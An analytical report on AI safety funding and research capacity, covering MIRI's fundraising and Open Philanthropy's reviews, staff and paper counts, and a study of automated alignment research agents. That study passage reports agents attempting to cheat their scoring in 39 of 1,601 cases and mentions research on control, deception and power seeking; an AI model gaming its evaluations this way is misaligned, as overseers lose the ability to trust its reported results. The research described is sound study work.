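MIRI's fundraising went worse the next year. It had planned to raise $1.6 million to $2 million from other donors in addition to $500,000 from Open Philanthropy. Its autumn fundraiser had a basic target of $750,000. Four days before the end, it had raised about $384,000, which Soares estimated was between 35% and 60% of what he would have expected from earlier years. About $205,000 more arrived in those last days, bringing the total to $589,248 from 251 donors. Other donors covered the $160,000 shortfall in November and December.

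MIRI's income from sources other than Open Philanthropy was about $1.02 million when Soares gave his progress report. Later gifts brought it to roughly $1.4 million by 22 December, although some of the money counted in the fundraiser may have been pledges. MIRI would have needed another $200,000 in the last nine days of the year to reach the bottom of its planned range. It had received about $1.6 million in 2015, so income from these sources probably fell a little and clearly fell short of the growth MIRI had hoped for.

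Soares said he would be concerned if donors were leaving MIRI's costs to Open Philanthropy. That would be crowding out, in which money from one source reduces what others give. If the $500,000 grant caused the whole shortfall, donors gave between $200,000 and $600,000 less because of it, depending on which end of MIRI's plan is the right comparison. That would have offset 40% to 120% of the grant. The top of that range is implausible, since donors who merely thought MIRI needed less would have no reason to cut their giving by more than the grant supplied.

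Some of what donors did later fits this explanation. After MIRI said publicly that it was still short of money, donors filled the gap within two months. Cotton-Barratt, who gave to MIRI for the first time that winter, also cited the missed target. But many people give to charity in December anyway, and some of them would have given to MIRI regardless of what it announced.

In *The AI Safety Landscape* (2016), Peter McCluskey thought that MIRI should have found it easier to raise money, because mainstream researchers now took its concerns seriously and it was becoming more competent. It had won a large grant that it probably couldn't have won before, but donations from its usual supporters had stagnated. McCluskey inferred that some of them had been giving out of tribal loyalty. They wanted their side to win when people who worried about AI faced people who promoted it. By 2016 a talk by MIRI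 was hard to tell apart from one by a mainstream AI researcher, so there was no longer an obvious side to support.

He worried that a charity that loses donations when its opponents start to agree with it has a reason to look for new opponents, or to sound more alarmed than it is. He thought AI-risk organisations had resisted doing this, at least recently, and he made a modest donation to MIRI partly to avoid rewarding such behaviour.

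McCluskey's explanation, that tribal feelings influenced donations, is plausible given how political campaigns raise money. But his evidence was the pattern of donations itself, which other explanations fit equally well. He briefly mentioned one of them, that a lot of money was now going to other AI safety organisations. Farquhar found more than 50 organisations with AI safety programmes in 2016, compared with essentially two in 2014. A donor who cared only about reducing the risk might well have moved to one of the new ones.

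Open Philanthropy's announcement of its grant may also have discouraged donors, because it sharply criticised MIRI's research. One critic argued in the discussion that a mixed review from a large and respected organisation would make enthusiastic donors lukewarm. Soares accepted that some reasonable donors might hold back after learning of the disagreement. This would differ from crowding out, because the donors would have changed their minds about MIRI's work rather than its finances.

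The timing doesn't distinguish these two explanations, because donors learned of the money and the criticism from the same announcement. MIRI also said when it launched the fundraiser that a few regular donors were giving less than usual that year, which may have had nothing to do with Open Philanthropy. There were so few large donors that much of the shortfall could have come from two or three of them giving less for personal reasons, such as buying a house.

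The drop in fundraising from 2015 to 2016 also looks larger than it was. MIRI ran two fundraisers in 2015 and one in 2016. The first 2015 fundraiser had 263 donors and the autumn 2016 one had 251, so donors did not leave in large numbers. Crowding out probably played some part, given how quickly people responded to the news that MIRI was short of money, but the records can't show how large a part. A short survey of people who gave in 2015 but not in 2016 would have been much more informative than the totals.

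### MIRI's income since then

MIRI ran its last fundraiser of the decade in 2019. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, generous support in 2020 and 2021 meant it did not need to run another after that. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024. By the end of 2025 it had turned mainly to public warnings and policy work. It expected to have $10 million in reserve and set out to raise another $6 million to reach its target of $16 million.

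| Period | Raised in fundraisers | Other income | Yearly budget or spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $597,000 | Not stated | $950,000 |
| 2015 | $955,000 | About $630,000 | $1.65m |
| 2016 | $589,000 | $500,000 from Open Philanthropy and about $800,000 from others | $1.75m |
| 2020 to 2024 | No fundraisers | Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 | $5.4m to $7.7m |
| 2025 | $1.8m, plus a $1.6m matching grant | Not stated | About $7.1m |
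| Early 2026 | No fundraiser | $12.9m from two donors | About $8m (projected) |

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 people gave $1.8 million and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, added $1.6 million. The total of $3.4 million was 57% of the target but more than MIRI had raised in any earlier fundraiser. Donors were as slow to give as in 2016, with more than two thirds of their money arriving on or after Christmas Day, including $582,000 on 31 December. This suggests that Soares had less reason for alarm in October 2016 than he thought.

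McCluskey might see this as some support for his theory. MIRI was now openly campaigning against the companies racing to build superintelligence, so its supporters again had opponents, and they gave more than ever. But two of its leaders had also just published a bestselling book, and the matching grant rewarded donations. New donors outnumbered returning ones by 195 to 155, though they gave only 38% of the money, so publicity seems to explain the result at least as well as old loyalties do. MIRI thought a fall in cryptocurrency prices might have reduced donations.

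In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser, which had missed its target. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune finances most of Coefficient Giving's grants, gave $10 million. Together they gave about seven times as much as the 350 other donors. In 2015 MIRI had told Maxwell Fritz that large donors are slow but would probably come in the end. They did, but much later than a small donor at the time would have guessed.

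These gifts show how hard it is to know what a small donation achieved. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would pay its $1.6 million only if other donors matched it, so each dollar they gave, up to $1.6 million, brought in another. The anonymous donor offered roughly what MIRI still lacked. If small donors had given another $500,000, that donor might have given $500,000 less, leaving MIRI with the same amount. Nobody could have known this on 31 December. Small donors to any organisation with rich supporters face the same difficulty, and mainstream endorsement has given many specialist organisations richer ones.

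### Donors who attract other donors

Large funders can also have the opposite effect, called crowding in, where their money attracts money from others. Matching grants do this deliberately, as did the National Science Foundation's AI safety programme, which offered $20 million over two years, $5 million of it from Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Moskovitz and his wife, over twice as much as the year before. That total covers every cause it works on, and much of the outside money it has raised in recent years was for global health, so it is weak evidence about AI funding.

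The shares in the bulletin are more relevant. Coefficient Giving accounts for almost three quarters of the 2025 total but only a little over half of the 2026 total, even though it expects to give far more in 2026, so giving by other funders is growing faster. This change is hard to credit to Coefficient Giving, since a good part of it comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose money comes from OpenAI.

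The largest potential donors also work in the AI industry. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, a pledge worth about $21 billion on estimates of their fortunes at the time. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the figure at $37.8 billion in March. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put it at $112 billion in November, after Anthropic's shares began trading. The pledge's value had grown more than fivefold in ten months because investors had revalued the company.

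Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff don't belong in a table of spending yet. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, stresses that the founders can change their minds and that the value of their pledge depends on the share price. Anthropic has also matched gifts from staff, by as much as three to one, but many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Not all the money will go to AI safety. Some donors will prefer to fund malaria nets or political candidates, and Anthropic's staff had already given candidates about $400,000 by March.

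The prospect of the money has affected other donors. In late 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, reasoned that if a lot of money was about to reach the charities he cared about, his own donations would do more good before it arrived. Coefficient Giving has made a similar argument for its own spending. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar they receive now helps them use the later money well. Expected donations can therefore encourage people to give now, the reverse of what Soares feared in 2016. By the same reasoning, ordinary donations will do less good once the new money comes.

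According to Transformer, MIRI and campaigners for a halt to AI development are unlikely to receive much from people whose wealth depends on Anthropic. The head of one such campaign group, PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. The accusation is one side of a dispute, and Moskovitz's $10 million for MIRI shows that a donor with close links to the field's main funder will sometimes fund a critic of AI companies.

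Groups that check the companies' work face a different problem. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has noted that its employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits that might review its safety claims. An evaluator that depended on these donations would find it harder to publish results unfavourable to Anthropic, and people would have more reason to doubt its favourable ones. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and from anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It therefore could not use donations from Anthropic's founders to replace gifts from small donors, even if the founders gave away billions of dollars.

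## Staff and research output

Coefficient Giving says it has more promising projects than people to work on them, so the growth in funding is a poor guide to how much research is now being done. Counts of staff and papers are a better guide, and they also give some idea of where the research happens and therefore how far it overlaps with the work of specialist organisations.

### Counting the staff

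McAleese, who added up the field's grants, also estimated in 2022 that about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each the labour of one person working full time) worked on technical AI safety and 100 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His later estimate, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), was about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. The technical FTEs worked at 67 active organisations, and the curve he fitted to the data rises by 21% a year.

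McAleese used an AI search tool to find organisations, then estimated from their websites how many staff worked on safety. For past years, he assumed that each organisation had always been its present size. His model therefore includes 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind for every year since its founding in 2010, although Farquhar thought it had three or four at the end of 2016. The model also shows about 50 people in the field in 2015. A reader who remembered the field that year estimated no more than 30, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Overcounting staff in the early years makes the field's growth look slower than it was.

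McAleese's two direct estimates imply that technical staff grew by about 26% a year between 2022 and 2025, but some of that growth came from finding groups he had missed. A reader noticed that he had revised his figures for earlier years upwards, and inferred that the true number for 2025 might also be 50% to 100% higher than his count. McAleese replied that a new assumption about the groups' past sizes explained part of the revision.

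Readers also disputed individual entries. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley thought it had about 18 technical FTEs, not 10. Others were surprised to see only 40 listed for Anthropic and 30 for Google DeepMind, and one believed that DeepMind's team had passed 40. McAleese had tried to include only teams working full-time on safety, and accepted that he might have missed people at such fast-growing companies. He may have overcounted at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where he listed 25 non-technical FTEs. Someone who worked there guessed that perhaps a quarter of them dealt with risks from very advanced AI. His figure of five for MIRI looks too low, since it would put MIRI's budget at about $1.4 million per person.

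Adding up his technical entries by type of employer gives this split:

| Employer | Technical FTEs in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profits, start-ups and other independent groups | 332 | 55% |
| University groups | 131 | 22% |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 90 | 15% |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% |

The boundaries are rough. The first row includes businesses such as Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, and the second includes CHAI, which most people would call a specialist organisation. A researcher at CHAI pointed out that the list leaves out many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety but don't belong to a group with safety in its name.

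The figure for the large companies is the most doubtful. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey by a research consultancy, put safety staff at less than 5% of the workforce at each of five large AI companies. But it also estimated that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff worked "in some sense" on what it called iterative alignment, or adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on its outputs. Most belonged to the companies' post-training teams, which turn a raw model into a usable product. If all 500 were added to McAleese's list, the companies' share would rise from 15% to a little over half. So whether the specialists still do most of the technical work depends on whether this kind of training counts as safety research.

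No comparable count seems to exist for 2026. A writer who gathered the published material on hiring that April found no reliable headcount, but expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete AI safety fellowships during the year, about twice the entire staff McAleese had counted. Many of them won't find jobs in the field, because organisations lack experienced researchers to supervise them, and research managers are particularly hard to find. An extra junior researcher may therefore add little at the moment, while an extra supervisor could make several juniors useful.

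### Counting the papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, has measured safety research most broadly. It trained a machine-learning model to pick out articles on AI safety, security and related concerns from a large database. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that about 45,000 such articles appeared between 2018 and 2023, and that yearly output grew by 312%. Safety research was still only about 2% of AI research, because the rest of the field was growing too. The figures are estimates, since the model misclassifies some articles and the data exclude unpublished work and articles available only in Chinese.

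ETO says it had to write its own definition because the subject has no authoritative journal, no category of its own in the main repositories and no accepted standard for what belongs in it. Other researchers have defined the subject differently and got very different results.

| Counted by | Period | Items | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2018 to 2023 | About 45,000 | Articles from anywhere on AI safety in a very broad sense |
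| A dataset of conference papers | 2019 to 2026 | 2,328 | Safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences |
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | Safety and reliability papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities |
| Arb Research | December 2024 to November 2025 | About 800 | Links to papers, posts and organisations in technical safety |
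| Delaney and colleagues | January 2022 to July 2024 | 80 | Papers by three companies on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents |

Specialist organisations hardly appear in the article counts under ETO's definition. Carnegie Mellon University ranks first for 2019 to 2024, with 646 articles, and the rest of the top ten are universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two large companies. The top ten companies include the German engineering firm Bosch, with 93 articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A donor worried about extinction would presumably not expect more help from Bosch than from Anthropic's alignment team, so these totals are a poor measure of the overlap with specialist work.

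The conference dataset uses a narrower definition. Its compilers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 accepted papers and exclude those on fairness, hallucinations and ordinary reliability. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in the part of 2026 that the data cover. The compilers then searched the safety papers for links to known safety organisations, company safety programmes and funders. They found such links in five of the nine papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 from 2026, so most authors now seem to come from outside the established field.

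That is the clearest sign in the publication record that mainstream researchers have gone beyond agreeing with the specialists, but it is less clear that they are doing the specialists' work. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the papers, and methods for training models to behave well account for 457. Only nine deal with control, the study of how to get useful work safely from a model that might be working against its developers. Some of the gap arises because specialists put a lot of their work in reports and blog posts, which the dataset leaves out. The compilers also think they missed about a tenth of the links to safety organisations.

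### What the companies publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, looked more closely at what specialists could leave to others. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, they sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic. Thirty-one were about improving the use of human feedback in training, and 19 were about interpretability. Only one involved model organisms, which are models deliberately made to misbehave. None dealt with control or with the risks that arise when several AI systems interact.

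Companies don't publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They concluded that companies had little reason to do much more work on model organisms, the safety of interacting systems or "safety by design", which includes attempts to prove mathematically that a system will behave in a certain way. They thought these areas might progress slowly without outside money, but warned that a funder would also need to know which of them were promising.

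Since then, gaps in what companies publish have had a mixed record as a guide to which areas they will go on neglecting. Delaney and colleagues didn't list control as an area likely to stay neglected, and by late 2025 Anthropic and Google DeepMind both had teams working on it. Arb Research listed OpenAI as active there too. But Delaney and colleagues did list model organisms, and Anthropic now has a team that tests alignment methods on them. A gap in publications is a reason for a donor to look at an area, but it may close within a year or two.

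Specialists also seem to have changed what companies do on control. Redwood Research was working on it before the companies published anything about it, and its work influenced Shah at Google DeepMind. Such adoption increases the value of Redwood's past work, but not necessarily that of its next paper on control, because several well-funded teams can now write similar ones.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six universities. It found 795 safety and reliability papers from the universities and 383 from the companies, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for such work than any of the universities. Citations may partly reflect the companies' fame, since researchers are bound to read papers about the models they use every day.

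The companies also concentrated on testing and aligning models before release. Only 4% of their papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with problems with models in use that Strauss and colleagues considered high-stakes, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical or financial advice. Outsiders can't easily fill this gap because the companies hold the records of how people use their models, so another university researcher without access to them may achieve little, however neglected the topic.

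None of these counts splits output cleanly between specialists, companies and universities. Strauss and colleagues left out the specialists. Many papers have authors from more than one kind of institution, and fellowship programmes place newcomers with company mentors, which makes their work harder to classify. The growth rate is also uncertain. Arb Research included about 200 links in its 2023 review, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but its *Methodology* attributes the increase partly to a more thorough search and puts the field's growth at only about 20% a year.

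### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, argued that academics in neighbouring subjects contributed at least as much to AI safety, to within an order of magnitude, as the people who worked on it explicitly. He counted the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind in the explicit group, along with the specialist institutes, including those based at universities. McAleese later cited this rough calculation when discussing university spending.

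Leech started from an estimate that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. He then asked how much of their work might help to make very advanced AI safe, either directly or because it improved the safety of present systems in a way that would carry over. Let *C* be the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and *S* the share that aims at short-term safety. Let *a* be the part of the capability research that also helps with short-term safety, and *b* the part of short-term safety research that helps in the long term. The relevant share of the field is then

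*C* × *a* × *b* + *S* × *b*.

Leech multiplied this by the number of academics, then cut the result by 80% because people who aren't trying to solve a problem are less likely to solve it. He considered this a severe discount. He also left out industry and every academic field except computer science to get a lower bound.

To illustrate the estimate with invented numbers, suppose there are 90,000 academics, with 90% of research on capabilities and 2% on short-term safety. Suppose also that 5% of the capability research helps with short-term safety, and that 10% of short-term safety research carries over to advanced AI. Then 0.65% of the research is relevant, which corresponds to 585 people, or the equivalent of 117 specialists after the discount. Leech's lowest count of the explicit field was 37 full-time contributors to its main research forum, and the highest was about 110 researchers who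 had published in 2019. The two groups are therefore similar in size, even though only about one academic in 770 is, in effect, doing specialist work. But if 1% of short-term research carries over instead of 10%, the academics are equivalent to only 12 specialists.

Leech was highly confident that the academic contribution was notable, but had little confidence in his particular numbers. He also found several useful ideas from two decades of mainstream research, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's goals from their behaviour. Buck Shlegeris, who later led Redwood Research, replied that Leech's own comparison counted against him, because Leech considered two ideas from the explicit safety field in 2019 alone more significant than the whole list. Leech answered that he had listed only the ideas he happened to know.

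Shlegeris gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He thought that alignment needed people's full attention and that the explicit field did something like 70% of the valuable work, which would still leave almost a third to outsiders. Another commenter was unsure whether working on a relevant topic without having the long-term risk in mind reduced its value by 10% or by 98%. In the invented example, a 10% reduction leaves the equivalent of 527 specialists, and a 98% reduction leaves 12.

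Others questioned what the total would mean even if it were right. One commenter observed that many zoologists study animals, yet nobody concludes from this that animal welfare gets plenty of attention. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours pointed out that almost every cause gets indirect help of this kind, so the ranking of causes changes only if AI safety gets an unusually large amount. Leech agreed, but thought the absolute amount still mattered to anyone planning a career in safety, who would want to know whether "a giant wave of thousands of smart people" was coming.

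A further objection, more important for donors to specialist organisations, is that if safety requires several things at once, much academic work on one can't make up for the absence of another. Academics may study robustness thoroughly, for example, while hardly anyone studies how to detect hidden aims in a model. In that case, the academic work complements the specialists' work rather than replacing it.

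Leech later wrote that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound. The conference papers support his prediction that many more academics would arrive, but they don't settle how useful those academics are, which was the main disagreement in 2020. One commenter who largely sided with Shlegeris had already suggested that industry might do the work without academia ever getting involved, and the size of the companies' post-training teams fits that guess fairly well.

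### Safety benchmarks and general capability

A related dispute concerns research that improves both safety and capability. Leech counted some of this work in the academics' favour, but it is also the work companies have most reason to do anyway.

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and elsewhere published *Safetywashing*, a study of AI safety benchmarks. They scored dozens of language models on general capability and checked how closely those scores correlated with the models' scores on each safety benchmark. On many benchmarks the correlation was high, so a developer could raise its safety score just by building a more capable model. Ren and his colleagues worried that companies would present ordinary progress in capability as progress on safety.

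A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores closely match general capability. A model that knows more will tell fewer falsehoods out of ignorance, which benefits its users. But a donor has no reason to pay for an improvement that the next model will bring anyway. If much of the safety literature pursues such scores, the number of papers overstates how much extra safety research mainstream interest has produced. Specialists can also make the mistake of pursuing such scores.

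Researchers have since built tests that separate the two better. Ren helped create MASK, a 2025 benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will state something it knows to be false. Greater knowledge alone doesn't help a model pass. MASK was one of the benchmarks in an Anthropic study that bears more directly on the value of human researchers.

### Automated alignment researchers

Models now help to build their successors, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether they can also speed up alignment research. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker one's supervision. A month earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced faults such as flattery and political bias with little human help.

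Chen, Wen and Kirchner published the most detailed study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in August. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small open models. The faults included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their results before trying again.

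Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score it closed. They rejected any method that clearly damaged general capability. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods kept working on larger models.

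The models got worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, so the gains did not come from making them more capable. On five faults the drop was about 10 to 12 points. The check for damage was too coarse to reject these methods, so "preserving capability" here means that capability did not collapse.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety and a published paper on one of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours.

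Chen and colleagues said they did not treat this as a direct comparison between agents and human researchers, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. This is a serious limitation, because on three of the seven faults no human idea both passed the capability check and improved the score, and people usually discover such problems on a first attempt and fix them on a second. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, a selection that favours lucky ones, and the strongest human researchers may not have taken part. In its summary, Anthropic contrasts the 85% of the gap that agents closed on deception with 20% for people, but the 20% is the average of six researchers' proposals. The best automated method on that fault did only 20% better than the best human one.

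Running five agents for two full days would cost about $960 in model fees, not counting the chips. That would buy less than one working day from a human researcher at the $150 an hour Chen and colleagues paid. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results in a comparison of 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without.

The agents still depended on human work in other ways. They mostly refined published techniques, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same technique. Chen and colleagues ran only one test without the literature review, in which the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29% to 21%. People had also chosen the faults and built the public benchmarks. Agents need a benchmark to improve against, and new or rare kinds of misbehaviour may not have one. No one tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training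 on other tasks.

These results reduce the value of one kind of specialist labour. A junior researcher who tries out training methods on small models to raise a score on an existing benchmark now competes with an agent that costs about $4 an hour. Many newcomers to the field learn to do similar work. A specialist organisation may get more from spending a dollar on computing than on another such recruit, provided it has someone senior enough to judge the results.

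Other kinds of labour may become more valuable. Someone who identifies a new fault and builds a reliable test for it gives every automated researcher something to work on, including those inside companies. People also have to check that the agents aren't cheating. Chen and colleagues monitored for this and found attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents re-running the same method in the hope of a lucky score. They warned that a more determined agent might be harder to catch.

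Companies will have an advantage wherever the work requires an unreleased model. Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, improve an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. An outside group could copy the method, since Anthropic has published the software, but could not have run that experiment without Anthropic's permission.

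## Histories of MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and CHAI

MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley all worked on alignment when the large companies had very few people working on it. Mainstream endorsement affected them very differently. MIRI found it easier to publish and raise money, and then stopped publishing most of its work. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, less than a year after the heads of the main AI companies signed a statement about extinction. CHAI opened in 2016, when donors who wanted to support mainstream academics could give to a famous AI professor.

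### MIRI and its reviewers

Reviewers rejected some of MIRI's early papers because the motivation seemed strange, so MIRI began submitting stripped-down versions and putting the full ones online. MIRI blamed the reviewers' unease on the "AI winters", periods when the field suffered for having promised too much, which left researchers wary of anyone who talked about general intelligence. By August 2015 it had by its own count published seven peer-reviewed papers since early 2014, and was finding publication much easier.

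Endorsement explains only part of this. MIRI had recently turned from conferences and essays to research, so it would have published more research whatever reviewers thought. Three of the papers also went to an annual conference on artificial general intelligence, where their motivation is unlikely to have seemed strange.

Soares, answering questions online as So8res (*All of So8res's Comments + Replies*), said that a number of mainstream AI researchers had told him they had long shared most of MIRI's safety concerns but had felt uncomfortable saying so until very recently. He thought the Puerto Rico conference had helped, along with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and others.

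Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI had contributed to the earlier silence by often talking about alignment in ways that made mainstream researchers dismiss the problem, or avoid it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It gave no examples, so the claim is hard to assess. But if it was right, MIRI had delayed some of the endorsement that its supporters credited it with producing.

### Open Philanthropy's review in 2016

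In 2015 MIRI advised donors to wait a year or two for academics to respond if they wanted an independent assessment. The following year Open Philanthropy commissioned an assessment of five papers or results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months.

Four of the five papers dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi can reasonably give each possible digit a one-in-ten chance, although the answer is fixed. Ordinary probability theory doesn't explain how to do this, because it assumes a reasoner knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. The fifth paper was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems similar to itself.

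Four technical advisers (Amodei, Olah, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt) divided up the four written papers, with two advisers reading each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote further reviews. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, on "logical induction", and asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

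Most reviewers found the MIRI work they assessed technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one praised a paper on theorem-proving software as something few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy concluded that an intelligent graduate student working without supervision might have produced about as much in one to three years. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015.

For the comparison, Open Philanthropy had asked for work by MIRI's newer staff because it wanted to know what one more recruit would add. That is the right question for a donor deciding whether to fund one. Open Philanthropy also avoided older papers that Christiano might have helped to write. A poor result was therefore better evidence against expanding MIRI than against its whole record.

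The advisers also doubted that MIRI's research mattered much. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the leading systems are all built with deep learning, so that scenario now looks much more likely.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000. It was unsure of its assessment, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI. It also thought MIRI would bring more people and more varied ideas into the field, and would find it harder than most groups to raise money from traditional sources. The grant was partly a reward for describing the alignment problem early and for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. Those contributions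 don't bear directly on what additional money would achieve, but Open Philanthropy argued that an organisation that had been useful in unpredictable ways might be so again.

### The dispute over the review

Soares said he had warned Open Philanthropy that outsiders would probably not be impressed. He had estimated an 8% chance that they would think one of the papers was good, and a 20% chance for another. The proof in the first paper had taken less than a week. He thought the hard part of the research had been identifying the problem.

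A reasoner should respect the logical connections between statements. If one statement implies another, the second can't be less likely. It should also learn from patterns, so that if 90% of similar-looking statements have turned out true, it gives the next one about a 90% chance. Soares said MIRI had discovered that the obvious way to get either ability ruled out the other. Each of the two papers illustrated one method, and seeing why the methods clashed had led to logical induction. Soares blamed himself for explaining this badly. Halfway through the review, Dewey had written down what he understood, which showed that many of Soares's ideas had not got across.

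One critic found this defence more worrying than the review. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, so MIRI could hardly have expected a more sympathetic hearing. The critic thought that if 100 hours were not enough to convince Dewey, MIRI had little chance of persuading the wider AI community.

Cotton-Barratt, who gave to MIRI that winter, thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair because it is easier to make quick progress filling in the details of an established field than laying the foundations of a new one. Judging by the mathematics students he knew at Oxford, he found it plausible that the most talented could match MIRI's output, but he thought Open Philanthropy had implied a much lower standard. He agreed that MIRI's writing was often unclear.

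Steinhardt replied that the reviewers had cared about foundations too. One external reviewer had asked why MIRI's definition of coherent probabilities was the right one, and had noted that the paper ignored how much computation its method needed, although limited computation was the reason for studying the problem. Cotton-Barratt accepted that he had misjudged this part of the review. He and Open Philanthropy still differed on how to treat work whose value its makers can't clearly explain. Cotton-Barratt gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, partly because its researchers had once taken over a year to convince him of an idea he now thought correct. Open Philanthropy was more inclined to suspect that the work had less value to explain.

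Both attitudes are defensible, but only someone who knows the researchers can sensibly adopt Cotton-Barratt's, because a stranger who gives every obscure group the benefit of the doubt will fund a lot of bad research.

### The later grants

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half its budget. The main new evidence for the grant was one very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research.

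Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. A share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, and computer programs trade the shares using any pattern they can detect. The method sets prices so that no efficient program can keep making money without limit while risking only a fixed amount. If the prices never reflected some simple pattern, a program could exploit it, so they must eventually reflect it. The method is far too slow for practical use, but it showed that one set of probabilities could fit both logic and experience.

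Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance, but Open Philanthropy now saw a more robust case that the research had a small but real chance of proving extremely valuable. It also worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI, because it had by then funded several other AI-risk groups. The newer groups helped MIRI in this respect, because a funder with a varied portfolio could more comfortably include research that was unlikely to succeed.

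The critic of Soares's defence had bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. He lost, and the winner sent the money to MIRI. Another forum participant complained that Open Philanthropy had made a much bigger grant with a much shorter explanation, relying on one anonymous expert and a paper that had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. When she asked for the reasoning, Open Philanthropy replied that it did not have permission to share it. Her complaint was reasonable. Anonymity can make a reviewer more candid, but donors had no way to check the most important piece of evidence for the grant.

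MIRI's grants continued to grow. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, lists a later grant of about $2.65 million over two years. According to Longterm Wiki, an online compilation less reliable than the funders' own records, the largest was $7.7 million in April 2020. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for more than two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable. By 2020 most of MIRI's research was secret, so outsiders could not tell whether such a case existed.

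### Research behind closed doors

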